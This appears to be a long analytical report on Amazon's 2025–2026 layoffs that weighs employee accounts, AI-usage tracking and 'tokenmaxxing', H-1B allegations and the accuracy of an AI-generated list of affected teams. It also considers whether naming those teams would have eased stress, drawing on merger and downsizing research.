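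Halverson writes that some employees felt anxious and took on extra work between the two rounds of layoffs. An AWS security engineer who was laid off on 28 January said he had seen the cuts coming for three months and had felt extreme pressure to do more. "Everyone ramped up their effort," he said. His own workweek went from 40 hours to 80.

Amazon had not described either round as a judgement on performance, so the extra hours may have made no difference to who stayed. But employees did not know the criteria or which teams would be cut, and working harder was one of the few things they could do. The engineer can speak reliably about his own hours, but his claim about "everyone" is an impression, and he made it just after losing the job he had worked those hours to keep.

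A second Seattle Times article, Fu's *Amazon laid-off workers face stagnant job market in Seattle*, quotes a software engineer with more than a decade at the company. Days before he lost his job, he and his colleagues were commiserating on Slack about their fear of layoffs. The article also reports that Laura Close, who runs a career coaching firm for Seattle's technology workers, had seen a 36% rise in enquiries from Amazon employees over the previous eight weeks. The rise could reflect anxiety among people who still had jobs, but it could just as well reflect enquiries from employees laid off in October, whose 90 days were running out.

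A scientist laid off in January wrote in a widely shared post that headcount on their team was so tight that managers frowned on even short breaks at Thanksgiving and Christmas, according to The Free Press Journal. The scientist could not understand why Amazon would cut someone from such a team. This is one person's account of one team, but it shows how a layoff can seem arbitrary to someone whose team could barely spare them for a holiday.

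### The request for accomplishments

In early January, about three weeks before the second round of layoffs, news came out that Amazon wanted corporate employees to list three to five accomplishments that showed their best work. They also had to say what they would do to keep growing at the company. *Amazon demands proof of productivity from employees, asking for list of accomplishments* (Angelo, 2026) describes the request, drawing on an internal guideline that Business Insider had obtained.

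The request was part of Forte, the performance review that helps set pay. Earlier versions included softer questions, such as "When you're at your best, how do you contribute?" The new guideline was less harsh than the headlines suggested, because employees were invited to include risks they had taken that didn't work out. Angelo cautions that a revised review does not mean a company is planning layoffs, and lists of achievements are common in corporate reviews.

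Still, employees who had read in October that Amazon aimed to cut as many as 30,000 jobs could easily have taken the request as a demand to justify their own. None of the accounts links the answers to who was laid off in January. Amazon declined to comment to Angelo.

### The open letter

In late November 2025, more than 1,000 employees, whose names are not public, signed Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *AI Open Letter* to Jassy and his leadership team. The letter accuses Amazon of making staff use AI while it invests in a future "where it's easier to discard us". Jassy had promised that AI would make the remaining jobs more exciting. The signers wrote that they instead got higher expected output, shorter timelines and orders to build AI tools for wasteful purposes, with little investment in their careers.

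Besides jobs, the letter covers Amazon's carbon emissions and its work for police, the military and immigration authorities. Paoli (2025) reports in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* that the signers demanded renewable power for all data centres, a say in how the company uses AI, and a pledge that its AI would not serve violence, surveillance or mass deportation. Someone could have signed because of the data centres without having any complaint about their workload.

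Paoli adds that the signers ranged from Whole Foods cashiers to IT support technicians. A thousand people are about 0.06% of Amazon's whole workforce and at most 0.3% of its corporate employees. But signing a public letter against your employer during layoffs takes courage, and many people who agreed with it may have kept quiet. Amazon called the claim that it had abandoned its climate goals "categorically false". On AI and job cuts, its spokesperson referred Paoli to Galetti's October memo.

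### Finding out on 28 January

The security engineer got a phone notification at 3 a.m. to re-enter the password for his Amazon account. When the password didn't work, he checked his email and found that he had been laid off. If that was Seattle time, he knew about 80 minutes before the time stamp on Bloomberg's story. Amazon had kept to its old rule that people should hear from the company first, at least in his case.

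Fu's software engineer lost access to his work computer immediately. "It's like you're totally isolated and there's no one you can talk to," he said. The colleagues with whom he had shared his worries were on Slack, and he no longer was. (If this happened to many people, those with first-hand knowledge of a cut often could not post about it, and the messages behind the Pippin list would have come largely from colleagues who remained.)

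He planned to apply to other teams at Amazon, which was also why he wanted Fu to withhold his name. Laid-off staff told The Seattle Times they would get about three months of paid leave, followed by severance based on their years at the company. Close said her clients' job searches used to take four to nine months and now took 12 to 18. The paid leave would cover about a quarter of a 12-month search, and Close described people who sold retirement stock or took out second mortgages when the money ran out.

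### Claims that managers track AI use

Two senior employees, who spoke to NPR anonymously because they feared for their jobs, said managers expected them to use AI to make up for colleagues who had gone. They also said managers had a dashboard showing how often people used AI tools, and they expected this usage to count in performance reviews.

Amazon's spokesperson replied that leadership does not instruct managers to include AI use in evaluations. In that reply, the spokesperson did not deny that the dashboard exists, and the statement would be true even if some managers considered AI use on their own.

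Other employees described similar monitoring. Fu's engineer said he had to document his use of AI constantly and estimate how much money it saved, and he wondered whether he had been helping to eliminate his own job. In the Daily Herald's *Some companies tie AI to layoffs, but the reality is more complicated*, N. Lee Plumb, who lost his job in January after eight years at Amazon, said that managers received reports on people who weren't using the tools and spoke to them about it. He had no personal reason to resent the reports, since by his account only five people in the company used Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, more than he did or had reached more milestones with it.

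Later events support much of this. In May 2026, Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) reported that staff were giving AI agents needless work so that managers would see higher usage. Tokens are the small units of text or other data that an AI model processes, and "tokenmaxxing" means using more of them just to raise the count. Some employees did it to climb Kirorank, an internal leaderboard of activity on Kiro. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Amazon dropped the leaderboard that month and said it had never been a formal or approved tool.

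On 27 October Amazon published a memo to its software engineers, which Terkowitz (2026) introduced in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. Tilo (2026) points out in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that its position is awkward. The engineering leaders called measures such as token use "deeply flawed" but thought they tracked useful output well enough for engineers to consider them when thinking about their careers. The leaders said managers should look at the tenth of their staff who use AI least, to find out why, and the tenth who use it most, to check that they are getting more done. Engineers whose work doesn't benefit from current tools should document why, and the leaders promised to treat this as "a finding, not a failing". Amazon also aims for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week.

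Amazon itself provides good evidence that it measures AI use. The memo does not cover performance reviews or promotions, so it is still unclear whether the measurements affect formal reviews. An engineer who reads that people who don't adopt AI "are falling behind" will probably assume that the measurements do affect reviews.

### What people blamed for the layoffs

Some employees thought people had lost their jobs because of AI. A software engineer who still worked at Amazon told Halverson that the tools helped with repetitive tasks and could speed up her work. But she was troubled that staff improved the models every day by using and correcting them, "and in turn we're treated as completely expendable", she said. She feared where this would lead, though she did not claim to know that AI had replaced anyone in January.

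A woman who had worked at Amazon for about 11 years came closer to claiming that. The Mainstream summarises her LinkedIn post, in which she said she had streamlined her team's systems for years, then watched automation take over the processes she had improved until little of her role was left. It was her second layoff at the company. Her account is specific and plausible, and she knew the work better than any outsider, but she would not have seen how her managers reached their decision.

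Plumb disagreed, writing on X, "It wasn't performance, and it wasn't AI." (The Mainstream calls him Nick Plumb and the Daily Herald calls him N. Lee Plumb, but both describe a man who spent eight years at Amazon and worked on AI, so they are almost certainly the same person.) He blamed outsourcing and a wish to cut experienced, expensive staff. In the Daily Herald interview, he added that an overstaffed company can cut jobs, credit AI, and so give investors a story about efficiency.

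Plumb's heavy use of Kiro makes it unlikely that Amazon laid him off for resisting AI. It is weaker evidence that AI had nothing to do with his layoff. If the tools let four people do the work of five, even an enthusiastic user could lose his job. Plumb also had a political interest in the subject, because he was running for Congress in Texas on a promise to stop technology companies from relying on foreign workers with visas.

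Amazon told the Daily Herald that AI was "not the reason behind the vast majority of these reductions". That doesn't rule out AI as the reason for a minority of them. Even 5% of the 16,000 cuts would be 800 people, so the woman with 11 years' service could be right about her own job even if Amazon's statement is true.

The security engineer thought Amazon was trying to replace certain roles with AI and that this would go badly, because the tools make people more efficient but don't do their jobs. He had worked in the industry for 30 years, and the situation reminded him of the dot-com boom. He thought companies might have to hire again.

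### Allegations about H-1B visas

Some people alleged that Amazon had favoured foreign staff on H-1B visas, which let US employers hire skilled workers from abroad. The most widely shared claim came from an anonymous Reddit post quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site. The writer described a team of eight senior developers with similar lengths of service and said Amazon had laid off three of them, "and it just so happened we were all the Americans". Commenters suggested that Amazon preferred visa holders because they find it hard to change employers and are therefore easier to control.

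If the three were the only Americans on the team of eight, a random draw would pick exactly those three about once in 56 times. But Amazon's cuts reached a great many teams. Among several hundred like this one, a handful would lose all their Americans and nobody else by chance, and those are the teams whose members would post about it. Other commenters said visa holders in their organisations had suffered more.

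PPC Land also cites government figures that show Amazon's main US services company had 13,265 approved H-1B workers in the 2025 fiscal year, more than any other employer. The figures show that the company relies heavily on the visa, but not who lost their jobs. A proper test would compare the share of visa holders Amazon cut with the share of other staff it cut in the same kinds of job and at the same level. Only Amazon, or a court that ordered it to produce its records, could supply those numbers.

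This is a serious accusation, because discrimination by national origin is illegal in the United States. The public evidence is a few anonymous anecdotes, some of which support the claim and some of which contradict it. PPC Land's article includes no reply from Amazon.

### Morale later in 2026

Some employees who were angry about the layoffs had still liked their jobs. Several people who spoke to The Seattle Times said they had loved working at Amazon, for the difficult problems and for their colleagues. One of them, the security engineer, had worked 80-hour weeks there. "Yeah it got brutal," he said, but he did not "regret for a minute" having been there. Matt McLain, who forecast how many workers Amazon would need until he lost his job in October, told NPR that he was grateful for his time there and sad that it was over. He was still looking for work three months later.

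In April, Business Insider published interviews with 12 current and former employees. Layoffs were the change that had affected people most, according to the summary in *Business Insider interviewed 12 Amazon employees* (Drecksler, 2026). Those who remained were anxious and faced stricter reviews. Opinions about AI varied widely. Andrew Z. Chen, a software engineer, could no longer imagine a working day without it, whereas a former product manager in Los Angeles said that people adopted it more from "fear of irrelevance" than from excitement.

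One of the 12, a Seattle employee in his twenties, said he was "more burned out than I've ever been". Drecksler quotes him to show how people experienced the rule requiring five days a week in the office, so his comment should not be counted as a reaction to the layoffs. A data scientist who lived seven minutes from his office said the same rule had helped him concentrate on his career.

In July, CNBC reported that employees said their workloads were growing and their work-life balance was getting worse as fewer people covered the same work, according to The Next Web's *Amazon has cut 57,000 jobs*. That matches what the two NPR sources had said in January about using AI to fill the gaps. It is also what one would expect if a company cuts nearly a tenth of its office staff in three months without dropping a similar share of its projects. However, an AWS engineer who lost his job in January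 called the layoff a blessing in disguise and mentioned the office rule and the pressure to use AI.

Some staff dealt with that pressure by joking about it. 404 Media's *Sloppenheimer* describes a Slack channel where employees post memes about Amazon's AI coding product and call its output "slop". The jokes show irritation with the tools, but people who are fairly content at work joke about it too.

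People at other technology companies felt like this too. A program manager at Microsoft told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the mood there was "tense", that he had little confidence he could avoid a layoff, and that criticising AI was "death for your career". Meta employees were guessing at their own company's next cuts on Blind, an anonymous message board. The job market was poor across the industry, so some of the anxiety at Amazon would probably have existed whatever Galetti had written in her memos. It is not possible to tell from the employees' accounts how much of the anxiety was due to Amazon's own decisions.

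### The Connections survey

Most of these accounts came from people who had just lost their jobs or were willing to take a risk by talking to journalists. Someone who kept their job, had a normal week and thought the cuts were sensible had little reason to contact a reporter. The accounts can also understate discontent, because employees hoping to be rehired, as Fu's engineer was, have a reason to soften what they say, and the most frightened may say nothing.

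Collecting more answers does not correct for bias in who responds. In September 2024, employees ran their own survey on the five-day office rule, and respondents rated their satisfaction at an average of 1.4 out of 5. Fortune (2024) noted that staff had shared the survey in a pro-remote-work Slack channel with more than 30,000 members, which probably pulled the average down.

Amazon's Connections survey is a much better instrument. Amazon uses it to question warehouse and office workers about their jobs every day, and repeats some questions regularly so it can follow the answers over time. Del Rey (2024) explains in *Amazon often says its employees are satisfied* that employees may decline to answer and that managers see only combined results. Neither managers nor other leaders see results for teams of fewer than four people. Amazon has cited Connections results when responding to reports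 of unhappy staff.

Many employees told Del Rey that they distrust those results because their colleagues don't answer honestly. In a team of four or five, a manager who sees one bad score can often guess who gave it. Some managers coach their staff on what to answer, and one employee said that hers "regularly bullies us to give better scores". Some employees give good marks to protect a manager they like from blame for things the manager can't control. Amazon's spokesperson, Margaret Callahan, said that company policy forbids managers from influencing answers, that responses are confidential, and that these anecdotes don't reflect most people's experience.

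All of these pressures push scores up. If they stayed constant, scores would be too high, but a fall after January would still be visible. But layoffs probably make the pressures stronger, because an employee who thinks another round may be coming has more reason to give safe answers. Scores could therefore hold steady, or even rise, while morale falls.

Layoffs also change who answers the survey. If the 16,000 people who left had been less happy than average, the company-wide score would rise without anyone's mood improving. The fairest comparison would follow the same people, all still employed, from September 2025 to spring 2026, with someone outside Amazon collecting the answers.

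News accounts of the cuts cite no such figures from Connections or any other representative survey of corporate staff before and after January, though Amazon may have them. The employees' testimony is good evidence that some were frightened and overworked between the two rounds, and that others were still complaining of heavy workloads in July. The testimony alone doesn't show what share of Amazon's office staff felt that way, or how much that share changed after 28 January.

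## How accurate the AI-generated list was

Amazon did not verify the Pippin list, so outsiders can only compare it with other reports of who lost jobs. It matches them fairly well. All nine units named in retellings of the list have at least some support elsewhere, and no other account contradicts them. But much of that support is vague, and most of it comes from employees' messages, as the list itself did.

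### The list compared with other reports

Business Insider reviewed internal messages about layoffs in five units, separately from the list. On the day of the cuts, Reuters' *Amazon axes 16,000 jobs as it pushes AI* (2026) named the units where employees had said online or by email that they were affected. The last column shows Reuters' forecast from the previous week.

| Unit on the Pippin list | Messages seen by Business Insider | Employees' reports to Reuters, 28 January | Reuters forecast, 22 January |
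|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock | Yes | Only "multiple AWS units" | Only AWS as a whole |
| Redshift | Yes | Only "multiple AWS units" | Only AWS as a whole |
| ProServe | Yes | Only "multiple AWS units" | Only AWS as a whole |
| Database and networking teams | No | Only "multiple AWS units" | Only AWS as a whole |
| Prime | Yes, the subscription service | No, but Prime Video | No, but Prime Video |
| Delivery | Yes, Delivery Experience | Yes, last-mile delivery | No |
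| Alexa | No | Yes | No |
| Retail functions | No | No | Yes |
| People experience groups | No | No | Yes, as human resources |

Delivery is the best-supported entry on the list, because Business Insider and Reuters both name it in nearly the same terms. The database and networking teams have the weakest support, since the only evidence for them is general reports that AWS lost people. It is doubtful that the list's "Prime" matches the "Prime Video" in Reuters, because they are separate services and one could lose staff without the other.

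Reuters also heard from employees in Prime Video, devices and advertising. These teams do not appear in the retellings of the list, but the full list may have included them, so they cannot be counted as omissions.

### Why the agreement is weak evidence

The five matches in the Business Insider column may not be evidence that the list was accurate, because the retellings may have taken those names from Business Insider's own review.

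Even if the names do come from the list, the value of the review depends on who wrote the messages. Business Insider calls them "internal messages", which covers both notes from management and Slack posts by colleagues. A vice-president's note telling Redshift staff about cuts would be close to official confirmation. Slack posts would be much weaker evidence, and some could be the same posts that Pippin summarised. According to CRN, Business Insider was also the first to report the memo from two AWS executives, so its reporters were seeing messages from management that week.

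Reuters' reports are more reliable in one respect, because the employees were describing their own experience. But the reports are not fully independent of the list, since the same person could have posted on Slack and emailed a reporter. If that person was wrong about which unit their team belonged to, the list and the news story would contain the same mistake.

Other articles add little. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees to prioritize growth areas* (2026) repeats the units Reuters listed but omits that employees had named them. Al Jazeera's *Amazon cuts thousands of jobs amid AI push* (2026) credits Reuters for its list of Prime Video, AWS and human resources. Someone who counted these reports as separate sources could easily count Reuters three times.

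Reuters' forecast of 22 January is the most independent evidence, since its sources knew about the plans and weren't reading that day's chat. It is also the main evidence for the entries on retail and human resources. But Amazon's staff had read the forecast too, so if someone repeated its prediction about human resources on Slack, Pippin could have treated that as a report of actual cuts.

A guess that a large unit lost jobs is also likely to be right. Amazon cut about 4.6% of its corporate jobs. If it had chosen people at random, a team of ten would have had a 37% chance of losing at least one person, and a unit of 100 a 99% chance. Real layoffs are concentrated in certain teams, which lowers both figures, but a unit with several hundred people would probably still have lost someone. An employee who knew nothing about the cuts and named Amazon's best-known units would have done well in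 the table above.

### What the Washington filing shows

On Monday 2 February, Washington State released the layoff notice that Amazon had filed. The notice covers 2,198 jobs, more than half of them in Amazon's core product and engineering organisations, according to GeekWire. Its figures do not depend on who chose to write a message. Amazon's spokesperson had declined to break the cuts down by city, Daily Fly reports, so the notice was also the first detailed official information about the Seattle area.

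CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* gives the fullest account of the job titles:

- software development engineers at levels I, II and III, who made up the largest group, with hundreds of jobs
- product, project and technical program managers
- data, security, front-end, quality assurance and business intelligence engineers
- applied scientists, research scientists and designers
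- solutions architects, sales operations staff, business analysts and economists
- dozens of administrative staff, including executive assistants and HR assistants
- directors of finance, software development, research science, design and creative marketing

Most of these titles are common to many teams, so they can't confirm the Pippin list. The exception is HR assistants, who presumably worked in human resources. Their inclusion in the filing gives some support to the list's entry for people experience groups, though the filing doesn't show how many of them left or from which teams.

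Job titles in the filing can't rule out cuts to a unit either. GeekWire found that advertising sales jobs, which Amazon had cut in October, were largely absent from the January filing, yet employees in advertising told Reuters they had lost their jobs. Both reports can be true, because the filing lists an engineer who builds advertising software as a software development engineer, and the sales staff may have worked in another state.

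Building addresses don't reliably show which teams were cut either. In the October filing, Amazon's Doppler building in Seattle accounted for about 361 of the lost jobs, according to Axios' *Seattle braces as Amazon cuts 2,300 jobs locally* (2025). At eight to ten people per team, those cuts could have eliminated about 36 to 45 entire teams or taken one person from each of 361 teams. Another 116 of the jobs belonged to remote workers, for whom a building address is even less informative.

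The filings also cover only a small part of the January round. California's filings list 769 jobs in the Bay Area and 256 in Southern California, according to Particle News. Fox Business' *Hundreds of NYC roles reportedly included in Amazon’s job reduction plan* reports a New York filing for roughly 135 jobs at one Manhattan office. Including Washington, the filings cover about 3,360 of the 16,000 jobs, or 21%. The rest were in other states or countries, or at offices whose filings these accounts do not include.

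Outsiders had better evidence about the October round. Business Insider saw an internal breakdown of about 7,500 employees Amazon had notified, a little over half of the 14,000. Such a breakdown counts people who received notices, whether or not anyone mentioned them on Slack. None of the accounts of the January cuts mentions a similar document.

The October breakdown can't substitute for a January one because the two rounds affected different jobs. GeekWire found that October's cuts in Washington state reached the games division and included legal and tax positions, while January's fell more heavily on the core technology organisation.

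### How a list made from chat messages goes wrong

Such a list can include only teams that someone wrote about. If everyone on a team loses access to Slack at once, the team may appear only if people on other teams mention it. Messages from 28 January also could not cover notices that Amazon had yet to send, and AWS had warned that employees outside the United States and Canada might hear later.

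A message can also name a team without being evidence that it lost anyone, as in "Is Redshift affected?" or "Redshift is fine." A language model will usually handle both correctly, but it is more likely to make a mistake somewhere in several hundred messages than in five. Rumours are harder to filter out, because a confident rumour can have the same wording as a first-hand report, and ten people repeating one colleague's guess can look like ten separate reports.

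The entry for retail functions may contain a mistake of this sort. The day before the announcement, Amazon had said it would close its 72 Fresh and Go shops (SiliconANGLE's count), and people were probably still writing about the closures on Wednesday. Amazon treated those job losses, including about 400 in Washington, as separate from the corporate cuts, but a summary of the day's chat could easily have mixed the two.

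The retellings of the Pippin list give no numbers, so one layoff can look like the loss of a whole team. "Bedrock" would be the same entry whether the service lost one engineer or a third of its staff.

Similar names get merged or altered as people pass them on. Business Insider wrote about the "Prime subscription service" and the "last-mile Delivery Experience team". The Hans India wrote about "Prime services" and "delivery operations", which are broader and could include Prime Video or people who run delivery depots. If these are the same units, the names became vaguer between two published articles. Team names would be harder to track accurately in hurried Slack messages full of abbreviations and nicknames.

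The model can also introduce errors of its own. Given many pages of chat, it may leave out a team that only one person mentioned, or add one that seems to belong, such as another AWS database alongside Redshift. Anyone with the original messages could find these errors by checking each entry against them. The employee may have done this before posting, but the warning that the information might not be fully accurate suggests some doubt remained.

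### Precision and recall

Two standard measures, precision and recall, separate these errors. Precision is the share of listed teams that had layoffs, and recall is the share of teams with layoffs that appear on the list. Rumours and misread messages lower precision, while affected teams that said nothing lower recall.

Suppose a company has 200 teams and cuts jobs in 60 of them. An employee makes a list of 45 teams, and 36 of those really did lose people:

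| | Lost people | Lost nobody | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Not on the list | 24 | 131 | 155 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Of the 45 teams on the list, 36 lost someone, a precision of 80%. The list included 36 of the 60 teams that lost someone, a recall of 60%. People on a listed team therefore have good reason to take it seriously. People on the other 155 teams can take only weak comfort from being left off, because 24 of those teams, or 15%, also lost someone. That is about half the 30% risk they would have assumed without the list.

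Precision and recall both depend on what counts as a team. If the employee grouped the 200 teams into 20 departments of ten and listed every department, recall would be exactly 100% because no department was left out. Precision would probably be close to 100% because, with 60 affected teams, almost every department would contain at least one, but readers would learn nothing about which teams were affected. The published names on the Pippin list are closer to departments than to teams of eight to ten people, so even a perfect score would not mean much.

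Neither precision nor recall can be calculated for the real list, because the full list, the number of teams Amazon had, and the number that lost people are not public. Precision would be easier to estimate, since someone with the full list could ask a colleague on each team. To estimate recall, they would also have to find the affected teams that nobody had mentioned on Slack.

Later announcements don't show whether the list was accurate. Betz reports that in December 2026 Amazon confirmed cuts in Kindle, books, Amazon Business and human resources. Human resources is also on the Pippin list, but a job cut in December is not evidence that the department lost people in January.

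Amazon almost certainly has a record that would settle how accurate the list was, because it had to know whom to notify. The record would need to show each notified person's country, notice date and team as of 27 January, before any reorganisation changed the team names. The dates would ensure that notices sent weeks later didn't count against the list. The record would also need to include people who then found another job at Amazon, because their old teams still lost them.

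## Whether naming the affected teams would have reduced the uncertainty

A list of teams published on 28 January would have come too late for most of the waiting. Amazon's office staff had already spent three months wondering whether there would be a second round of layoffs. That Wednesday they wondered whether they would receive a notice, and afterwards whether there would be another round. A list would have had a different effect in each of these periods.

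### The wait, the day and the aftermath

Employees waited 92 days, from the October announcement to 28 January, and the last six were probably the hardest, after Reuters reported that more cuts were coming. Only an earlier list of affected teams could have shortened the wait. Amazon had given that kind of early notice in March 2023. To do the same this time, it would have had to say in November 2025 which units had put off their cuts until the new year.

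People in all the other units could then have stopped worrying before Christmas, while people in the named units would have spent up to three months knowing that theirs was next. Some would have used the time well, by applying for other jobs or delaying a house purchase. Others would probably have reacted like the AWS security engineer, who worked 80 hours a week without any list showing that he was at risk.

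On the day of the layoffs, employees mainly needed to know whether more notices were coming. The AWS memo said that notifications in the United States and Canada were complete, which settled the question for at least some staff there. Galetti's memo gave no such assurance, so a Prime Video producer who had heard nothing by nine in the morning couldn't tell whether she was safe or her notice was late. One sentence saying that everyone affected in her country had been notified would have helped her more than a list of teams, because she would still have been waiting if her team was on the list. A list would mainly have told her which other teams had lost people, which is useful to someone who depends on their work.

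Afterwards, some employees abroad had to wait for consultation with their representatives. A list could have shortened the wait considerably for those whose teams were not on it, but the others would have learned of likely cuts before the consultation ended. Everyone else's remaining worry was about future cuts, and they could have learned little about those from a list of January's cuts.

### How a list changes each person's risk

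A hypothetical example shows the trade-off in naming the affected units. If all 16,000 cuts fell within units that employ 100,000 people, and Amazon named those units, employees there would know they faced a 16% risk of losing their jobs, and the other 250,000 corporate employees would know they faced none. If nobody knew which units were affected, all 350,000 could only assume the average risk of 4.6%.

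Naming the units relieves 71% of the staff, while the rest learn that their risk is three and a half times as high as they had assumed. The average risk stays at 4.6%, because the list doesn't change the number of jobs cut. If worry rises in proportion to risk, the extra worry in the named units cancels out the relief everywhere else. But if even a small risk causes serious worry, and a larger one causes only slightly more, the list greatly reduces the total worry.

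The zero risk outside the named units also depends on the list being complete. If 5% of the cuts, or 800 jobs, fell outside those units, the people there would have a risk of about 0.3%. That is still far below 4.6%, but if the company had told them they were safe, it would have misled 800 people.

How long the alarm lasts also matters. A list released a few hours before the last notices would worry 100,000 people for a morning, while one released in November would worry them until January.

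### An experiment on uncertainty and stress

*Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) describes a laboratory experiment on how stress responds to risk. On each of 320 trials, the 45 participants saw one of two pictured rocks and guessed whether a snake was underneath. Whenever there was a snake, they got a painful electric shock to the left hand, whatever they had guessed. The chance of a snake under each rock changed every 26 to 38 trials, so participants had to keep revising their estimates. They guessed correctly 68% of the time.

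Every few trials they also rated how stressed they felt. The researchers used each person's guesses to work out how likely that person thought a shock was, and then compared several explanations for the stress ratings. The best one was the uncertainty of the current outcome, which they measured as

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

where p is the probability of a shock. This is zero when a shock is impossible or certain, and highest, at 0.25, when the chance is 50%. Recent shocks raised stress too. Physical measures agreed with the ratings: uncertainty predicted both pupil size, which the team analysed in 22 participants, and the skin's electrical conductance, in 37.

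Applied to layoffs, the formula gives 0.044 for a risk of 4.6% and 0.134 for a risk of 16%, so uncertainty in the named units roughly triples. Adding it up over all 350,000 employees shows how much the result depends on how specific the list is:

| Staff in the named units or teams | Risk for each of them | Uncertainty for each of them | Total uncertainty, compared with no list |
|---|---|---|---|
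| 350,000 (no list) | 4.6% | 0.044 | – |
| 100,000 | 16% | 0.134 | 12% lower |
| 32,000 | 50% | 0.250 | 48% lower |
| 20,000 | 80% | 0.160 | 79% lower |

On this measure, a list of small teams helps much more than a list of large units, which hardly helps at all, but the small teams are the ones Amazon had the best reasons not to name. The 32,000 people in the third row would also be as uncertain as possible.

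The formula is a rough guide at best for Amazon. Participants could forget a shock a minute later and try again, but a laid-off employee may need a year to find another job. The formula also treats a 90% risk of a layoff as no more stressful than a 10% risk, which is hard to believe for people who depend on their salaries. It is more plausible below 50%, where it predicts that stress rises with risk, as common sense suggests.

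The participants' own estimates of uncertainty also predicted their stress better than the true odds did, which may matter more here. An Amazon employee who had followed the news since October might have put her risk of being laid off at 40%, nearly nine times the average. If Amazon had then told her that her unit would lose 16% of its staff, the news would have been better than she expected. A list that included the size of each team's cut could therefore calm some of the people on it, while team names alone would be less likely to.

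### Candid communication during mergers

The closest thing to a test of openness is a field experiment by Schweiger and DeNisi (1991) at a company that had just announced a merger. Employees at one plant received a "realistic merger preview", a programme of frank communication about what was going to happen, while employees at another received limited information. The researchers collected data four times and found that the preview reduced the merger's harmful effects on staff for as long as the study lasted. On some measures, employees who received the preview returned to roughly where they had been before the announcement.

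This is good evidence that frankness can help while people are still waiting, which is the period that mattered most at Amazon. Its obvious weakness is that each group had only one plant, so a better manager at one of them could explain some of the difference. The preview was also a continuing programme, whereas a list of teams is a single document that doesn't tell the people on those teams what will happen to them.

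Later studies of mergers had similar findings but weaker designs. Kramer, Dougherty and Pierce (2004), in *Managing Uncertainty during a Corporate Acquisition*, surveyed pilots three times while another airline was taking over theirs, with 140, then 126, then 104 taking part. Communication helped reduce the pilots' uncertainty and predicted how they felt. *The impact of change process and context on change reactions and turnover* found that employees who attended more information sessions about a merger were less anxious, as were those who got better information. The sessions may have calmed people, or the most anxious employees may have stayed away or thought poorly of whatever they heard.

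*Impact of hospital mergers on staff job satisfaction* tracks how satisfaction changed as hospitals merged. It was above its earlier level while managers consulted staff, fell while staff waited to hear whether the regulator would allow the merger, and recovered after approval. It fell again once the merger was complete and the promised benefits had failed to appear. The researchers identified these stages from the changes in satisfaction, so uncertainty is their interpretation of the first fall. But the pattern suggests that a decision can bring relief even when it leads to disruption. This supports a shorter gap between Amazon's two rounds of layoffs, with or without a list of affected teams.

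Managers could talk to their staff directly instead of publishing anything, as merger research described by the University of Kentucky suggests. The research recommends that senior managers sit down with their direct reports and discuss how a merger will affect those employees' jobs, rather than rely on videos and town halls to explain its benefits. Those employees should then do the same with their own staff, down to the front line. Without such conversations, employees turn to rumours and imagine every possible change.

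At Amazon, a manager could have told a team of nine on 28 January that it was losing nobody, or that it was losing two people who already knew. Each employee would have learned what they most needed to know without anything about a small team appearing on a public website. This only works if managers have the information and employees believe them. Employees who had read the false sentence in the Project Dawn email the night before had some reason to doubt what their managers told them.

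### Research on staff who remain after layoffs

A list could at most remove the distress that comes from not knowing. Research on people who keep their jobs suggests that some of their distress has other causes.

*Association of company downsizing with the risk of mental distress among employees* (Degerud, Marti and colleagues, 2025) used Norway's 2013, 2016 and 2019 national surveys to follow people who stayed with the same company from one survey to the next and had no mental distress at the start. Among the 1,300 whose company had cut staff, the odds of becoming distressed were 57% higher than among the 2,571 whose company had not.

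| Where the company cut staff | Employees | Odds of new distress, compared with no cuts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 1,300 | 1.57 | 1.16 to 2.13 |
| In the employee's own department | 784 | 1.78 | 1.26 to 2.49 |
| Only elsewhere in the company | The rest | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.95 |

The figure for cuts elsewhere is compatible with no effect. People seem to do better when they know that the cuts are somewhere else, but this is limited support for naming units. The two intervals overlap a good deal, so the difference between near and distant cuts could be chance. The employees in the own-department row had also lost colleagues and perhaps taken over their work, and an official list wouldn't change that.

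*Downsizing and purchases of psychotropic drugs*, a Swedish study, reviews the usual explanations for poor health among employees who stay after layoffs: job insecurity, a heavier workload and guilt about dismissed colleagues. It also describes an earlier study of municipal employees in Finland, which found that men and women who stayed after cuts bought psychotropic drugs at higher rates than employees whose workplaces had made no cuts. Purchase records are useful here because they don't depend on how people describe their mood.

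Swedish research from the pandemic also found harm. *Job loss and job instability during the COVID-19 pandemic* found a higher risk of anxiety among people whose workplaces had cut staff, and adjusting for earlier mental health problems made little difference. Based on other studies rather than their own data, the researchers suggest that job uncertainty and doubts about whether leaders were fair and open may have contributed. *Suicidal ideation and thoughts of self-harm during the COVID-19 pandemic* found more suicidal thoughts among people who remained after layoffs. The link was less certain for people who felt insecure at workplaces without layoffs, because their personalities might explain it.

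These studies are more relevant to Amazon than an experiment with shocks because they concern real jobs. But they cover whole workforces in Nordic countries. Americans often depend on an employer for health insurance, so losing a job at Amazon's Seattle offices may be more frightening than losing one in Oslo. On the other hand, software engineers tend to have more savings than most people. None of the research described here compares companies that named the affected departments with companies that didn't.

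### Amazon's smaller cuts after January

Whether employees had reason to keep worrying after January depends partly on what Amazon did next. Reuters' *Amazon Makes Fresh Job Cuts, Mainly in Retail Division* (2026) described a "series of small reductions" since the large round. The main ones were:

| When in 2026 | Where | Jobs cut | Did Amazon name the unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Robotics | No figure, but fewer than in January | Unclear |
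| May | Selling Partner Services | "Relatively small number" | Yes |
| July | AGI | "Some roles" | Yes |
| August | Offices and warehouses in Washington state | 121 | Unclear |
| Early October | Stores, the retail business | Fewer than 1,000 | Yes |
| Late October | Devices and services | About 250 | Yes |
| December | Books, Kindle, Amazon Business and human resources | Fewer than 1,000 | In part |

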